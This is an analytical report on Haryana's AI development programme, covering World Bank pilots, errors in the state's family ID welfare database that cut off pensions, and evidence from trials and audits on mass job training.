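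A court in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco has used a tool called Bastião since October 2023 to find mass-produced lawsuits with the same parties and arguments, a task similar to finding duplicate complaints. The court reports better efficiency but gives no figure. Judges and staff at first doubted that the software could recognise abusive lawsuits, and the court had to persuade them with demonstrations. Haryana's officials may have similar doubts about software that marks complaints as urgent.

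The Indian example in the collection is Nyaay AI, which classifies court cases and links related ones. India's Supreme Court and various High Courts use it, so it operates at a much larger scale than anything in the Sandbox. But the Bank's description doesn't include an error rate or a figure for time saved.

The numbers that the collection does give are hard to interpret. Albania reports accuracy of over 95 per cent for a tool that translates European Union law. A judge in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais can draft one kind of decision in 43 seconds instead of two hours, but that time covers only the drafting, and a judge still has to check the result. Neither account compares offices that had the tool with similar offices that didn't.

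J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, takes a similar view. Its *AI Evidence Playbook* says completed studies of AI in the social sector "are still scarce" and more research is needed before anyone can be confident about a particular use. Radiology has been studied more than complaint sorting, but even a strong result from another country would need checking in Haryana, where scanners and patients may differ.

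### The Seoul summit and "small AI"

The Pioneer reported that Bank officials told Saini in August about the Korean summit, where they planned to present the Sandbox's "achievements". The Sandbox had been open for only nine weeks.

The World Bank hosted the October summit in Seoul with two Korean ministries. Its announcement, *Global AI and Digital Summit* (2026), doesn't mention Haryana, and the ministers it lists as speakers are from Nigeria, Togo and Indonesia. The Bank may have shown the Sandbox in one of the invitation-only sessions, but this is unconfirmed. The Bank also invited the winners of a weekend hackathon scheduled for only two weeks earlier, so a tool didn't need a long record to get a place on the programme.

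The Bank launched its first digital strategy at the summit. Its priorities are reliable internet connections, affordable devices and data, digital services and skills, and preparing developing countries for AI, according to IANS's *World Bank unveils first digital strategy* (2026). A central part of the strategy is "small AI", which the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) describes as practical, affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems. One of the Bank's examples is a handheld device that helps health workers screen for TB without a constant broadband connection.

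Seoul was a slightly odd place to promote this idea because Korea's own policy centres on "Big AI", according to *Small AI to Big AI* (Choi 2026). Choi, a senior economist at the Bank, still thinks poorer countries can learn from that policy.

The Bank's case is partly about cost and partly about jobs. Indermit Gill, then its chief economist, said in August that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, but could make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2 per cent. The Sandbox's tools are likewise supposed to help officials, who keep the final decision.

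Haryana's five tasks are specific and local, but they fit the part about everyday devices less well, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon have offered cloud computing for the pilots. Saini's wish for a dedicated Haryana model could also conflict with the Bank's advice, depending on what he means. Training a large model from scratch would be expensive, but giving an existing model access to the state's laws and rules could be cheap enough to count as small AI.

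The strategy also proposes shared, pay-as-you-go access to the processors that AI needs, as an alternative to expensive national data centres. This access will begin in Africa and Latin America, and IANS noted that the announcement included no separate allocation for India, so Haryana shouldn't count on it for the Sandbox.

Each small tool needs its own data, testing and maintenance, a drawback that the Bank's argument can obscure. Five use cases could mean five companies, five contracts and five sets of errors for officials to monitor. The state also wants to add agriculture, transport, urban development, revenue, social welfare, environment and industry. A single general model that handled several of these tasks might be easier to maintain, even if it cost more to run.

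### From one pilot to the whole state

The Bank's August announcement also says that many AI pilots are under way and that "the bigger challenge is knowing which ones deliver results". Haryana could make this much easier by deciding how to measure its pilots before they start.

A pilot could begin by having a tool sort the same complaints as the clerks, but only the clerks' answers would be used. Reviewers would check a sample without knowing which answers were the tool's. This would show whether the tool was more accurate than the clerks, at no risk to anyone who had complained.

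The next step would be to let some offices use the tool, chosen by lot. For example, 20 of 40 offices could get it first, and the other 20 would get it later if it worked. The state would then compare how long people in the two groups waited for a solution. This would be better than giving the tool to one district, where complaints could move faster because of a new manager or a quiet month. The trial would need many offices because one unusually good or bad office can distort a small comparison.

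Such a pilot could show how often officials overrule the tool, whether they keep using it after the first few weeks and whether faster sorting leads to faster solutions. It could also show that the tool doesn't help. Because only one provider is chosen for each task, the department would then have no second tool to turn to, and officials would be under pressure to call the pilot a success. Publishing the pass mark in advance would make it harder for them to do so.

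Even a well-run pilot may be weaker evidence about statewide use than its organisers hope. The clearest case is teacher deployment, where a pilot district could get excellent results by filling its empty posts with teachers from neighbouring districts, but districts can't all do this at once. If the state has too few teachers in a subject, better postings can spread the shortage but can't end it.

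Complaint handling has a similar limit. Suppose 1,000 complaints arrive each week, officials can solve 800, and sorting takes up a tenth of their time. A perfect sorting tool would free enough time to solve about 890, leaving about 110 unsolved each week. In a pilot, a department may hide this limit by giving the chosen offices extra staff or attention.

People will also change how they write complaints once they learn that certain phrases bring a faster reply, and the tool will become worse at picking out the truly urgent cases. A Sandbox test on old complaints can't show this, because the citizens who wrote them didn't know that software would rank their complaints. A short pilot in a few offices might also end before the change happened, so the state would have to keep checking samples after adopting the tool.

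Cost is also hard to judge from a pilot, because others may cover much of it. Ganesan said that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were willing to provide cloud infrastructure for free, according to Asianet Newsable, and World Bank money will also support the chosen teams. A department that adopts a tool may later have to pay for the computing, the supplier's engineers and regular checks. It should ask each team to record how much computing and staff time the pilot uses, and work out the price per complaint or scan at normal commercial rates. It should also check that it can move the tool to another cloud company, since a supplier that provides free computing during a pilot may hope to charge for it once the department depends on it.

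## Haryana's experience with automated welfare records

Nobody can yet judge how the Sandbox's tools work in daily use, but since 2020 Haryana has used linked databases to decide who gets welfare. The system, called the family ID (Parivar Pehchan Patra), gives each household an eight-digit number and records its members' ages, incomes, jobs, property and deaths. Manohar Lal Khattar, Saini's predecessor as Chief Minister, launched it in July 2019 and made it compulsory for all welfare benefits a year later. It isn't part of the AI programme, but Saini's plans to share data between departments would probably build on it.

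### From a household record to a pension

A family's record starts with a declaration that an adult member signs. Software then uses the family's Aadhaar numbers, the biometric identity numbers India issues to residents, to find the same people in other government databases.

The state's June 2022 procedure for old-age pensions is attached to Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *The Number of discontinued Old-Age Pensions* (2023), a written reply to the state assembly. It runs on a monthly cycle:

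1. On the first of the month, software lists everyone who will turn 60 within three months and everyone over 60 who doesn't yet receive the pension.
2. If a person's age or income is unverified, a local committee checks it.
3. The database sends the verified names to the social justice department, which asks people whether they want the pension.
4. A district officer approves a pension for those who agree.
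5. Also on the first of the month, software compares the verified income of every existing pensioner and spouse with the limit, which was then Rs 2 lakh a year. The department stops the pension of anyone above it.

Starting a pension requires the person's consent and an officer's approval, but the steps for stopping one include neither. They also don't include a text message to warn the pensioner, though the department is supposed to send one when it restarts a pension. A pensioner whose income was recorded wrongly could first learn of the error when a payment failed to arrive.

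The Haryana Parivar Pehchan Act, 2021 allows the state to treat verified entries as "conclusive proof" of eligibility. Under a July 2022 notification, pension officers do not recheck a person's age, income or residence. An officer who meets a pensioner and knows that an entry is wrong cannot correct it, and has to report it through an online grievance system to the authority that runs the database.

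Ration cards depend on the same income figure. Families with incomes above Rs 1.8 lakh a year do not qualify as poor, and the system issues cards automatically once it has a verified income, according to ThePrint.

### Which parts are AI

In Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023), Khattar listed eight ways of checking a family's income. Six use existing records: tax returns, three kinds of state payroll and pension data, industrial wages, and payments to farmers for their crops. Another estimates income from electricity use. The last relies on a local committee of a government employee, a computer operator, a volunteer, a social worker and a student. Each member estimates the family's income separately, and "logic-based artificial intelligence" produces the final figure.

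That last step is the only one Khattar called AI. Ordinary software can look up a payment, compare an income with a limit and copy a death record from one database to another by following fixed rules. The AI may also be a simple formula, but the choice of formula can decide whether a family qualifies for a ration card. Suppose the five members estimate a family's income at Rs 1.2 lakh, 1.4 lakh, 1.5 lakh, 2.2 lakh and 4 lakh. The family would qualify if the formula used the middle estimate, Rs 1.5 lakh, but not if it used the average, Rs 2.06 lakh.

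Journalists from Al Jazeera and The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative group, asked the state for the formula and the source code but received no answer. They described their findings in the Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024). Without the formula, a family can dispute its income figure but can't show that the method was wrong.

In July 2026 Haryana stopped counting crop sales below Rs 5 lakh as income in the family ID, Punjab Kesari reported. A farmer who sells wheat for Rs 4 lakh earns less than that, because seed, diesel and perhaps rent come out of it. The change should help small and tenant farmers, but a family with a good harvest and low costs may now qualify for benefits meant for poorer people.

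### How living people became "dead"

In September 2022, Dhuli Chand, who was 102, rode through Rohtak in a mock wedding procession with a placard announcing that he was alive. His pension had stopped six months earlier because government records listed him as dead. His family had gone to district offices at least ten times. Officials released the pension only after the procession and a meeting with a local politician.

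Khattar later explained to the assembly how such errors happen (Haryana Vidhan Sabha, *Response to Calling Attention Motion No. 23*, 2023). Anyone who registers a death has to enter the dead person's Aadhaar number. Some people entered their own by mistake, and the link between the death register and the family ID then automatically marked them as dead.

On this account, a person made the original mistake and the software spread it. Al Jazeera blamed an algorithm in the headline of its investigation, but its reporters could not establish whether the errors came from data entry or from AI predictions. If Khattar's explanation covers most cases, a better AI model would not have helped much. A cheaper remedy would be to compare the name and age on the death registration with those in the Aadhaar record, and send someone to the house if they differ.

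Correcting the family ID was sometimes not enough. Ram Chander and his wife Ompati, both 60, lost their pensions in March 2022. By July the family ID showed them as alive, but another government database still had the error. Their pensions restarted about six months after they stopped.

Incorrect income records caused similar trouble. Daya Kor, a 64-year-old widow, lost her pension because her record showed that she and her nine-year-old granddaughter each earned Rs 6 lakh a year. Her son said officials wanted an income certificate before they would correct the family ID, but he needed the family ID to get the certificate. A rule that flagged high incomes for young children would have caught the error before it stopped her pension.

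More recent cases suggest that the problem persists. The Tribune reported that 52 pensioners in three villages in the Nangal Choudhary area had gone without their pensions for a year because records wrongly listed them as dead. In September 2026 Punjab Kesari reported the same error for Surjan Singh, an 80-year-old in Faridabad, whose records listed him as having died on 26 March 2025. The report does not trace the error to the family ID, so it may have started in the pension records.

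### What the counts can and can't show

Khattar gave the assembly several counts of stopped and restored benefits. The pension figures for early 2023 come from a second reply, the Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023).

| Benefit | Stopped | Restored or reissued | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pensions, 2022 to 18 February 2023 | 104,655 | 67,614 | 65% |
| Old-age pensions, reported August 2023 | 63,353 | 44,050 | 70% |
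| Ration cards stopped in December 2022 | 960,235 | 130,068 | 14% |

The 70 per cent is the share of stopped pensions that officials restored. It is alarming, but the errors affected a much smaller share of all pensioners. Haryana had about 17.5 lakh old-age pensioners in April 2022, so the 44,050 restorations amount to about 2.5 per cent of them, which is still a great many people to leave without money they were entitled to.

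One district, Yamunanagar, also distorts the first row because it accounts for 34,347 of the 67,614 restorations. Officials there restored 90 per cent of the pensions that had stopped, compared with 50 per cent in the rest of the state. A single mistake in Yamunanagar probably affected tens of thousands of records, although the reply gives no explanation.

Not every restoration proves that an entry was wrong. The income limit for the old-age pension rose from Rs 2 lakh in the 2022 procedure to Rs 3 lakh by January 2024, so some pensioners may have become eligible again. But the restorations also exclude eligible people who never complained. This matters most for ration cards, because the state reissued them in response to requests. If 10 per cent of the 830,167 families who did not get their cards back were eligible, another 83,000 families wrongly lost subsidised food.

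The Al Jazeera investigation reports that the state stopped the pensions of 277,115 elderly people and 52,479 widows over three years because it had recorded them as dead, and that several thousand of them were alive. Most of the others had died. Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *Number Pension Beneficiaries* lists 88,226 old-age pensions stopped because of death in 2019, before the state used the family ID to decide eligibility, and 71,873 in 2022. The 2022 figure is about 4 per cent of pensioners, a plausible death rate for people over 60.

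Between July 2021 and August 2023, 7,583 people asked the state to mark them as alive in its records. This is the closest thing to a count of living people recorded as dead, but it includes people who received no pension and leaves out anyone who gave up or didn't know how to apply. Khattar said officials had settled all but 160 of these requests, though "settled" could include refusals.

By following Ram Chander from office to office, reporters could show that a correction in one database had failed to reach another, which totals would not show. But press investigations found people who had complained or made the news, so they can't show how common an error is.

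### Payments to people who don't qualify

The figures for wrongful payments are even weaker. Before the state introduced the family ID, a 2007 survey of poor households led to a court case over ration cards that had gone to public servants and large landowners. One family had allegedly split itself on paper to get several cards. These examples show why the state wanted better records, but they don't establish how many cards were wrongly issued.

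By August 2023, the state had confirmed from the national death register that 17,661 of the people whose old-age pensions were still stopped had died. Haryana had presumably kept paying some of them after their deaths, but Khattar did not say how much or for how many months.

Recent swings in the number of ration cards suggest large errors in one direction or the other. ThePrint reported that the number of families on the poverty list fell from 5,237,671 on 31 March 2025 to 4,193,669 on 22 August. By January 2026 it was 3,988,155, according to figures that an opposition member of the assembly cited in Asianet Newsable. Poverty does not fall by almost a quarter in ten months, so either many of these families should not have had cards in early 2025, or many lost them wrongly afterwards, and quite possibly both. Saini told the assembly that families above the Rs 1.8 lakh income limit no longer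 qualified, but that restates the rule without showing that the recorded incomes were right.

In June 2026 officials were also checking whether 354,000 people listed in the family ID as living alone really did, Punjab Kesari reported. Many may, but families have a reason to register separately, because an elderly parent listed apart from a working son has a lower household income on record.

### The government's case

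Khattar's best argument was that the family ID lets the state find eligible people who have not applied. By 25 August 2023 it had led to 103,828 new old-age pensions, and the total number of pensioners had risen by about 61,000 since April 2022. The state had also issued 6.96 lakh Scheduled Caste certificates through the system. Applicants previously needed an affidavit and the approval of several local officials. They can now confirm their details online and print the certificate, which helps labourers who lose a day's pay on every visit to an office.

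In the same figures, Khattar reported that 18,871 people whom the database had selected for a pension declined it because the database had wrong information about them. He described this as "only 10.1%" of the total, but that is a high error rate for a system whose entries count as conclusive proof. Asking for consent gave these people a chance to point out the mistake before any money was paid, while pensioners whose payments were about to stop had no such chance.

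The savings are harder to credit to the family ID. At Rs 2,750 a month, the 19,303 old-age pensions still stopped in August 2023 would cost about Rs 64 crore a year, more than the Rs 47.82 crore that the state spent on the whole system in 2022–23. However, more than nine in ten of those pensioners were recorded as dead in the national register, which Haryana was already using to stop pensions in 2019, so the state could have made most of the saving without the family ID.

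Saini said in August 2026 that several states were studying the model, though their interest isn't evidence that its records are accurate. That month Delhi was considering a similar card in the name of each family's eldest woman, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi mulls Haryana’s family card to streamline welfare delivery, check duplication* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Hindustan Times' *Delhi reconsidering Haryana model for Parivar Pehchan ID* (2026) reported that officials there were reconsidering parts of the model because its family records might affect married women's inheritance.

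### What courts and later corrections changed

SFLC.in, a digital rights group, objected in a letter to the state that a scheme the state called voluntary was compulsory in practice and broke the Supreme Court's limits on the use of Aadhaar. Khattar told the assembly in 2023 that the 2021 Act complied with the Supreme Court's privacy ruling, and that the Punjab and Haryana High Court had dismissed two challenges to the family ID.

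The High Court has also let the state use the data to count people for municipal wards in Ambala, according to Supreme Today's *Use of FIDR Data for Municipal Ward Delimitation Upheld*. The same two judges decided Punjab and Haryana High Court's *Usha Rani and others Versus State of Haryana and others* (2026), and the title of an online copy indicates that the Constitution requires 2011 census data for reserving municipal seats for Scheduled Castes. Neither case tests whether individual entries are correct. If one entry in a hundred were wrong at random, ward sizes would hardly change, but a person whose entry was wrong could lose a pension.

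A case about medical expenses is closer to the pensioners' problem. According to the Punjab and Haryana High Court (2026), the state refused a retired police officer's claim for Rs 227,298 for his mother's hospital treatment because her name was missing from his family ID. Officials had started to use a welfare database as evidence of who depends on whom, which makes any gap in it more harmful.

The state held grievance camps after Chand's procession and lets families challenge entries online. It received about 53 lakh correction requests between July 2021 and August 2023 and resolved 88 per cent of them, though many were routine, such as 11.6 lakh mobile number changes.

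In July 2026, Haryana again allowed applicants to prove their age with their children's documents, Punjab Kesari reported. This partly restored a safeguard from before the family ID, when applicants who had no other proof of age could show a son's or daughter's birth or school certificate. People too old or too poor to have a birth certificate had needed this option most, but the state's 2023 list of documents accepted for the family ID left it out.

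In October 2026 the state also began to require the family head's approval before anyone could join a family ID, according to Punjab Kesari's *हरियाणा में फैमिली ID में 3 बड़े बदलाव* (2026). This should make it harder for computer operators to add people fraudulently, which Khattar had admitted was happening in 2023, but it gives one relative a veto. Under the 2023 procedures, the online system for challenging a caste entry or an electricity bill also sent its login code to the family head. A woman in a dispute with her husband's family could therefore struggle to get onto the record or to correct it.

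### A second version and a shared store of data

Saini told the World Bank in August 2026 that the state would develop a second version of the family ID to make it "more modern and user-friendly", The Pioneer reported. He also announced a data exchange policy, which would presumably set rules for the shared "data lake". An easier website would help people report mistakes but would not prevent mistakes from entering the record.

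Sharing data could reduce errors if departments compared their records and investigated differences, but it could also spread errors. Suppose five departments copy a false death entry, and a later correction has a 95 per cent chance of reaching each one independently. More than one in five people with such an entry would still be listed as dead by at least one department. The data exchange policy could prevent this by making the department that corrects an entry responsible for informing everyone who received it and for restarting any payment that stopped.

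Amar Ujala (2026) reported that in November 2026 the state placed the family ID and work related to HARTRON under the Citizen Resources Information Department. This should make it easier for the AI programme to get data. It would also give the department that holds the records a stake in the tools that use them, so someone outside the department ought to check both.

The state is separately preparing a "Digital Kavach" (digital shield) to protect citizens' data, according to Punjab Kesari. Such security can prevent data theft, but it does not correct wrong entries.

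Saini's proposed AI model would help officials apply Haryana's laws and procedures, but frequent changes to welfare rules make this difficult. A model trained on the 2022 pension procedure would recommend rejecting a couple with Rs 2.5 lakh a year, although the limit later rose to Rs 3 lakh. The model would need to look up the current rule, show the official the rule's text and date, and pass a test on past cases whenever a rule changed. Even then, it would give the wrong answer about Daya Kor if it took her income from the family ID.

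### What the ethical governance pillar would need to settle

These are problems for the programme's ethical AI governance pillar. Public accounts of the pillar are too vague to show what the state would have to do about testing, appeals, human review or publication. The Detailed Project Report is the natural place for such commitments.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, a national law passed in 2023, lets governments use personal data to provide benefits without fresh consent in many cases. It also requires an organisation to keep personal data complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to use the data for a decision about someone or pass it to another organisation. Data in both the family ID and the data lake is likely to be used in these ways. The central government issued the rules in November 2025 and set the main duties to begin 18 months later, in May 2027.

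The Act is weaker on appeals. Its right to correction covers data people have consented to share, so it may not help a pensioner whose data the state uses on other grounds. It also gives no general right to an explanation or to human review of an automated decision. The electronics ministry's AI governance guidelines, also from November 2025, go further and call for fairness, accountability, understandable systems and channels for complaints. But they are voluntary, so Haryana would have to turn them into its own rules.

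The most valuable rule would probably be to keep paying people until an official has contacted them and heard their side. Paying the 19,303 pensions for two more months while the state checked would have cost about Rs 10.6 crore, mostly for people who had died. A home visit could settle many of those cases in days. Under this rule, the 44,050 pensioners whose payments officials later restored might never have missed a payment.

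The state could also measure both kinds of error directly. Independent surveyors could visit 1,000 randomly chosen people whose benefits had stopped and another 1,000 who still received them, and check whether each decision was right. If 50 decisions in either group were wrong, that group's true error rate would probably lie between about 4 and 6.5 per cent. The survey would include people who never complained, and repeating it after the second version of the family ID arrived would show whether the new system was more accurate.

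## What trials and audits say about training 100,000 people

Economists have tested job training far more often than AI tools for government, with more than 20 randomised trials in developing countries. India's national auditor has also examined a skills scheme that certified 1.1 crore (11 million) people. The trials mostly covered trades such as tailoring, so they are only a rough guide to AI courses. But Haryana will face the same basic question of how many trainees will get work they wouldn't have found anyway.

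### What Haryana has said about its courses

The state has said much more about how many people it will train than about what they will learn. It is unclear even who the original 50,000 trainees are, because the cabinet called them professionals while Elets eGov called them youth. The state budget made the most ambitious promise, offering one lakh young people "advanced AI skills" for high-income jobs in the global digital economy, according to The Tribune's *Rs 474-cr AI Mission to future-proof Haryana workforce*. A young person who wants a well-paid job building AI systems may need more than a year of study.

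According to The Pioneer, the AI Gurukul was still "proposed" in August 2026, when Saini said that training would focus on industry's needs. Haryana has just over 20 districts, so if the planned district skill centres did all the training, each would have to train more than 4,000 people. The budget also included an "AI-driven Digital College", with ten more to follow if the first succeeds. It is unclear whether its students would count towards the target.

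Haryana ordered a skill-gap study on 20 April and expected the report in the first week of July, according to Udaya News. The study covers new technologies and the needs of emerging industries, so it should help the state choose its courses. But officials had planned to submit the AI programme's full design in June. If both dates held, the state designed the courses before it had the study's findings.

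### Literacy, use at work and specialist training

"AI training" can mean at least three quite different things. The lengths in this table are rough illustrations, since Haryana has not announced any.

| Kind of training | What a trainee should be able to do | Possible length | Sensible test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic literacy | Use a chatbot, spot a doubtful answer, protect personal data | A few hours to a few days | Score on a practical test before and after |
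| Use at work | Do an existing job better, such as accounts or customer service | A few weeks, part-time | Speed and quality of work; pay |
| Specialist | Build, adapt and test AI systems | Six months to two years | Skilled job and earnings a year later |

The mix of courses largely determines the cost. Suppose literacy training costs Rs 1,000 a person, a course for people in work Rs 15,000 and specialist training Rs 2 lakh. Haryana could give 80,000 people the first, 18,000 the second and 2,000 the third for Rs 75 crore, about a sixth of the programme's budget. Training all 100,000 as specialists would cost Rs 2,000 crore, more than four times the budget. These prices are invented, but the state almost certainly can't afford "advanced" skills for everyone unless it counts more basic courses as advanced.

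A mixed plan like this would be reasonable, but the state should say that most of the people counted in the headline number would have taken only a short introduction.

### What the trials found

In a typical randomised trial of job training, researchers recruit more applicants than the course has places for and allocate the places by lottery. Both groups wanted the training, so if the winners are later more likely to have jobs, the course is probably the reason. If 42 of every 100 winners have jobs and 40 of every 100 losers do, the course has raised employment by two percentage points.

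That is close to what most trials have found. McKenzie (2017), in *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries*, reviewed trials of training, wage subsidies and help with finding work. McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, gave a rule of thumb in a blog post, the World Bank's *The Iron Law of ALMPs*. Of every 100 people who are offered a place, perhaps two find work as a result. (ALMPs are active labour market policies, the economists' term for such programmes.)

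Carranza and McKenzie (2023) updated the evidence in *Job Training and Job Search Assistance Policies in Developing Countries* and were slightly more hopeful. The table gives their summary of the main results.

| Evidence | Rise in employment | Rise in earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Nine trials in McKenzie's 2017 review | 2.3 points on average | 11% (median), or $19 a month |
| A later analysis that added 14 newer trials | 4 points on average | 8.2% on average |
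| Five government schemes that each trained at least 5,000 people a year | 2 points or less, except for women in Colombia | Mostly below 8.2% |
| A charity's six-month courses in Uganda | 9 points | 25%, or $6.10 a month |

Haryana should probably expect results like those of the large government schemes. It would need to train more than 30,000 people a year, whereas BRAC, the charity that ran the courses in Uganda, taught 697 and chose its training providers for their quality. It is harder to hire good teachers and keep courses up to date in a large scheme, and trainees may compete with one another for the same jobs. A government scheme in Türkiye raised employment by an estimated 2 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 4.4, so it may have had no effect.

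Training can reduce employment if trainees raise their hopes, turn down ordinary jobs and look only for work in the field they studied. Carranza and McKenzie illustrate this risk with research from the Dominican Republic. Haryana's talk of high-income jobs in a global economy could encourage the same mistake, especially among people who have taken only a short course.

The gains in earnings are also small relative to the cost of training, even when the percentages look large. The Ugandan course cost $470 a person and raised earnings by $6.10 a month, so it would take more than six years to recover the money. A programme in Côte d'Ivoire raised earnings by 16.9 per cent, or $16.20 a month, but cost $2,045 a person, which would take more than ten years to recover.

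Public spending on training can still be justified. Firms may train too few people because workers can take their new skills to a competitor, and this seems especially likely with AI skills, which are useful in many industries. Poorer people often can't pay for a course or live without wages while they take it. Some gains also last. Up to ten years after a Colombian scheme for disadvantaged youth, its trainees were 3.8 percentage points more likely to have formal jobs.

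### Six months of tailoring in Delhi

The trial closest to Haryana took place in two poor areas of Delhi in 2010. *Learning and Earning* (Maitra and Mani, 2014) studied a tailoring course that two charities, Pratham and SATYA, ran for women aged 18 to 39 with at least five years of schooling. Of 7,525 eligible women, 658 applied. A lottery gave 442 of them a place, and the other 216 formed the control group.

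The course took up to two hours a day, five days a week, for six months. Trainees paid a deposit of Rs 50 a month, and those who stayed to the end got back Rs 350, slightly more than they had put in.

Six months after the course, 6 per cent of the control group had work. The rate was 6 percentage points higher among women who had won a place, whether or not they had finished. They also worked 2.5 more hours a week and earned an average of Rs 138 a month more than the control group, which averaged Rs 91. The gains were still there a year later. Researchers interviewed only 439 of the original 658 women in all three rounds, which weakens the result a little, but women dropped out of the surveys at similar rates in both groups.

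The charities spent Rs 1,910 a person. Dividing that by the 6-point effect gives about Rs 32,000, or roughly $640 at the time, for each additional woman in work. McKenzie's review puts the usual cost at $17,000 to $60,000. The Delhi course was cheap partly because it was part-time and needed little more than teachers, rooms and sewing machines. But the jobs were also small, including casual work and sewing at home, and the 150 per cent earnings gain is large mainly because the control group earned so little. Maitra and Mani estimated that the course would pay for itself in just under four years, including the value of the women's time.

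Only 56 per cent of the women who won places finished the course. Each additional ten minutes' walk to the centre was associated with a 14-percentage-point drop in the chance of finishing. Women who had completed secondary school were 25 percentage points more likely to finish. Married women with a mother-in-law at home were also more likely to finish, probably because the mother-in-law could look after the children.

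This suggests a risk in Haryana's plan for one skill centre in each district. A centre in the main town could be an hour's bus ride from many villages, and the people who live furthest away would be the most likely to give up. Online lessons would reduce travel but wouldn't help people who lack childcare or a good internet connection. The state could also hold classes in schools and polytechnics, and pay for travel. A meta-analysis by Levy Yeyati et al. found that the length of a programme, money for participants, individual follow-up and careful targeting all affect whether it works.

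The studies differ on how much certificates matter. In Delhi, attendance explained about 92 per cent of the earnings gain among women who finished, which suggests that skills mattered much more than the certificate. The International Growth Centre (IGC 2019) found that certifying skills raised earnings by 10 to 30 per cent. One explanation is that customers can judge a tailor by the stitching, while employers can't easily tell whether an applicant understands machine learning. A certificate may therefore be worth more in AI than in tailoring, but only if people can fail the test.

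### The cost of each additional job

The whole HAIDP budget comes to only about Rs 47,400 for each of the 100,000 trainees. An equal split among the programme's five pillars would leave about Rs 9,500 per trainee for training. The next table applies the effects measured in the trials to both figures.

| If Haryana's training matched | Additional people in work | Cost of each, whole budget | Cost of each, one-fifth of budget |
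|---|---|---|---|
| The better large government schemes (2 points) | 2,000 | Rs 23.7 lakh | Rs 4.7 lakh |
| The average trial (4 points) | 4,000 | Rs 11.9 lakh | Rs 2.4 lakh |
| The Delhi course (6 points) | 6,000 | Rs 7.9 lakh | Rs 1.6 lakh |
| The Ugandan courses (9 points) | 9,000 | Rs 5.3 lakh | Rs 1.1 lakh |

The upper rows are more realistic for a scheme of this size. Even those may be too high if most trainees take only a short literacy course, since the courses in the trials usually lasted three to six months.

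Whether an additional job is worth the money depends on what it pays. Suppose training raises the employment rate by 4 percentage points and the state wants trainees' higher earnings to match the cost of training within five years. If training costs Rs 9,500 a trainee, each additional job would have to pay about Rs 4,000 a month more than the person would otherwise earn, which seems achievable. At Rs 47,400 a trainee, it would have to pay almost Rs 20,000 a month more. Some trainees who already have jobs will also earn more, which would lower both figures.

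The trials measure the effect of being offered a place, whether or not the person finishes the course. If Haryana counts only people who finish towards its target of 100,000, and 56 per cent do so, as in Delhi, it will have to enrol nearly 179,000.

The programme will also need teachers. If every trainee took 260 hours of classes, about as many as in Delhi, in groups of 30, the state would have to provide roughly 870,000 hours of teaching. Doing so between December 2026 and March 2028 would take about 650 instructors, each teaching 1,000 hours a year. People who know AI well enough to teach it can often earn more elsewhere. A ten-hour literacy course would need only about 25 instructors over the same period, so the state will be under pressure to choose short courses even if it has the money for longer ones.

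### What auditors found in the national scheme

India has already tried to train people on a far larger scale through Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY), the central government's main skills scheme, which began in 2015. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025) covers the scheme's first three phases, up to 2022. Auditors visited eight states, though not Haryana, and analysed national data.

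The scheme certified 1.10 crore people against a target of 1.32 crore and spent Rs 9,261 crore, about Rs 8,400 per certificate. That is close to the Rs 9,500 per trainee that Haryana would have if the pillars shared its budget equally. But only 56.14 lakh of the certificates came from short-term training and special projects. Most of the rest went to people whose existing skills the scheme had assessed through Recognition of Prior Learning. These certificates can be useful, but assessing existing skills costs much less than teaching new ones. Haryana could reach its target quickly by testing people who already work in Gurugram's technology firms, but they would learn very little.

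Of the 56.14 lakh people certified after training, 23.18 lakh, or 41 per cent, found placements. Some of them would have found work without the scheme. If PMKVY raised employment by 4 percentage points, the average effect in trials, it created about 2.2 lakh additional jobs for this group, less than a tenth of the placements. The audit had no control group, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

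Even the number of placements is doubtful. Training companies in Kerala submitted incorrect documents as proof that trainees had jobs. The state recovered Rs 22.33 lakh and blacklisted the agency, according to the auditor's press release, *CAG Audit Report on Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025). In 24 training centres, biometric attendance devices were missing or did not work. The scheme enrolled people who did not meet its own rules on age, education and experience. It also lacked detailed information on which jobs were short of workers, and its courses did not match existing skill-gap studies.

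The Wire's *Dummy emails, strange bank account numbers, closed centres* reports that in the audited records, 94.53 per cent of trainees' bank details were zeros, blank or unavailable. Careers360's *PMKVY* reports that trainer IDs were missing for more than 61 lakh certified people, and that 34 lakh did not get a promised payment of Rs 500. The unpaid money comes to about Rs 170 crore. Missing bank details make it much harder to check whether a trainee existed, though they don't prove that the trainee was invented.

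The skills ministry told the auditors that it had tightened the fourth phase, which began in February 2023. It now checks identities through Aadhaar and tracks people for a year after certification. It is also linking enrolment to school records, which should help show whether applicants are dropouts. Jayant Chaudhary, the skills minister, told parliament in February 2026 that the findings were valuable and listed the new safeguards, KNN India reported. The changes are sensible, and it would be unfair to judge the current phase by the records of the earlier ones. But identity checks can only confirm that a trainee exists, not that the person learned anything.

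The World Bank's *Should developing country governments provide job training programs* points out that public training agencies often reward the number of people trained rather than the number who get jobs. Haryana's best-known target also counts people trained. Governments could instead hold back part of each training company's fee until its trainees have worked for some time. Carranza and McKenzie think this is promising in theory but hard in practice, because many governments can't measure the results reliably. The Kerala case also shows that companies may fake the evidence. If Haryana pays by results, it should confirm a sample of jobs directly with workers and employers, and pay more for a job that lasts a year than for one that lasts a month.

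### Will there be enough jobs?

Better courses can't create vacancies, and Carranza and McKenzie suspect that in many places the main problem is a shortage of good jobs rather than of skills. In a Mexican labour survey, unemployed people were 4.6 times as likely to say they had stopped looking because there were no jobs nearby as to say they lacked skills or experience.

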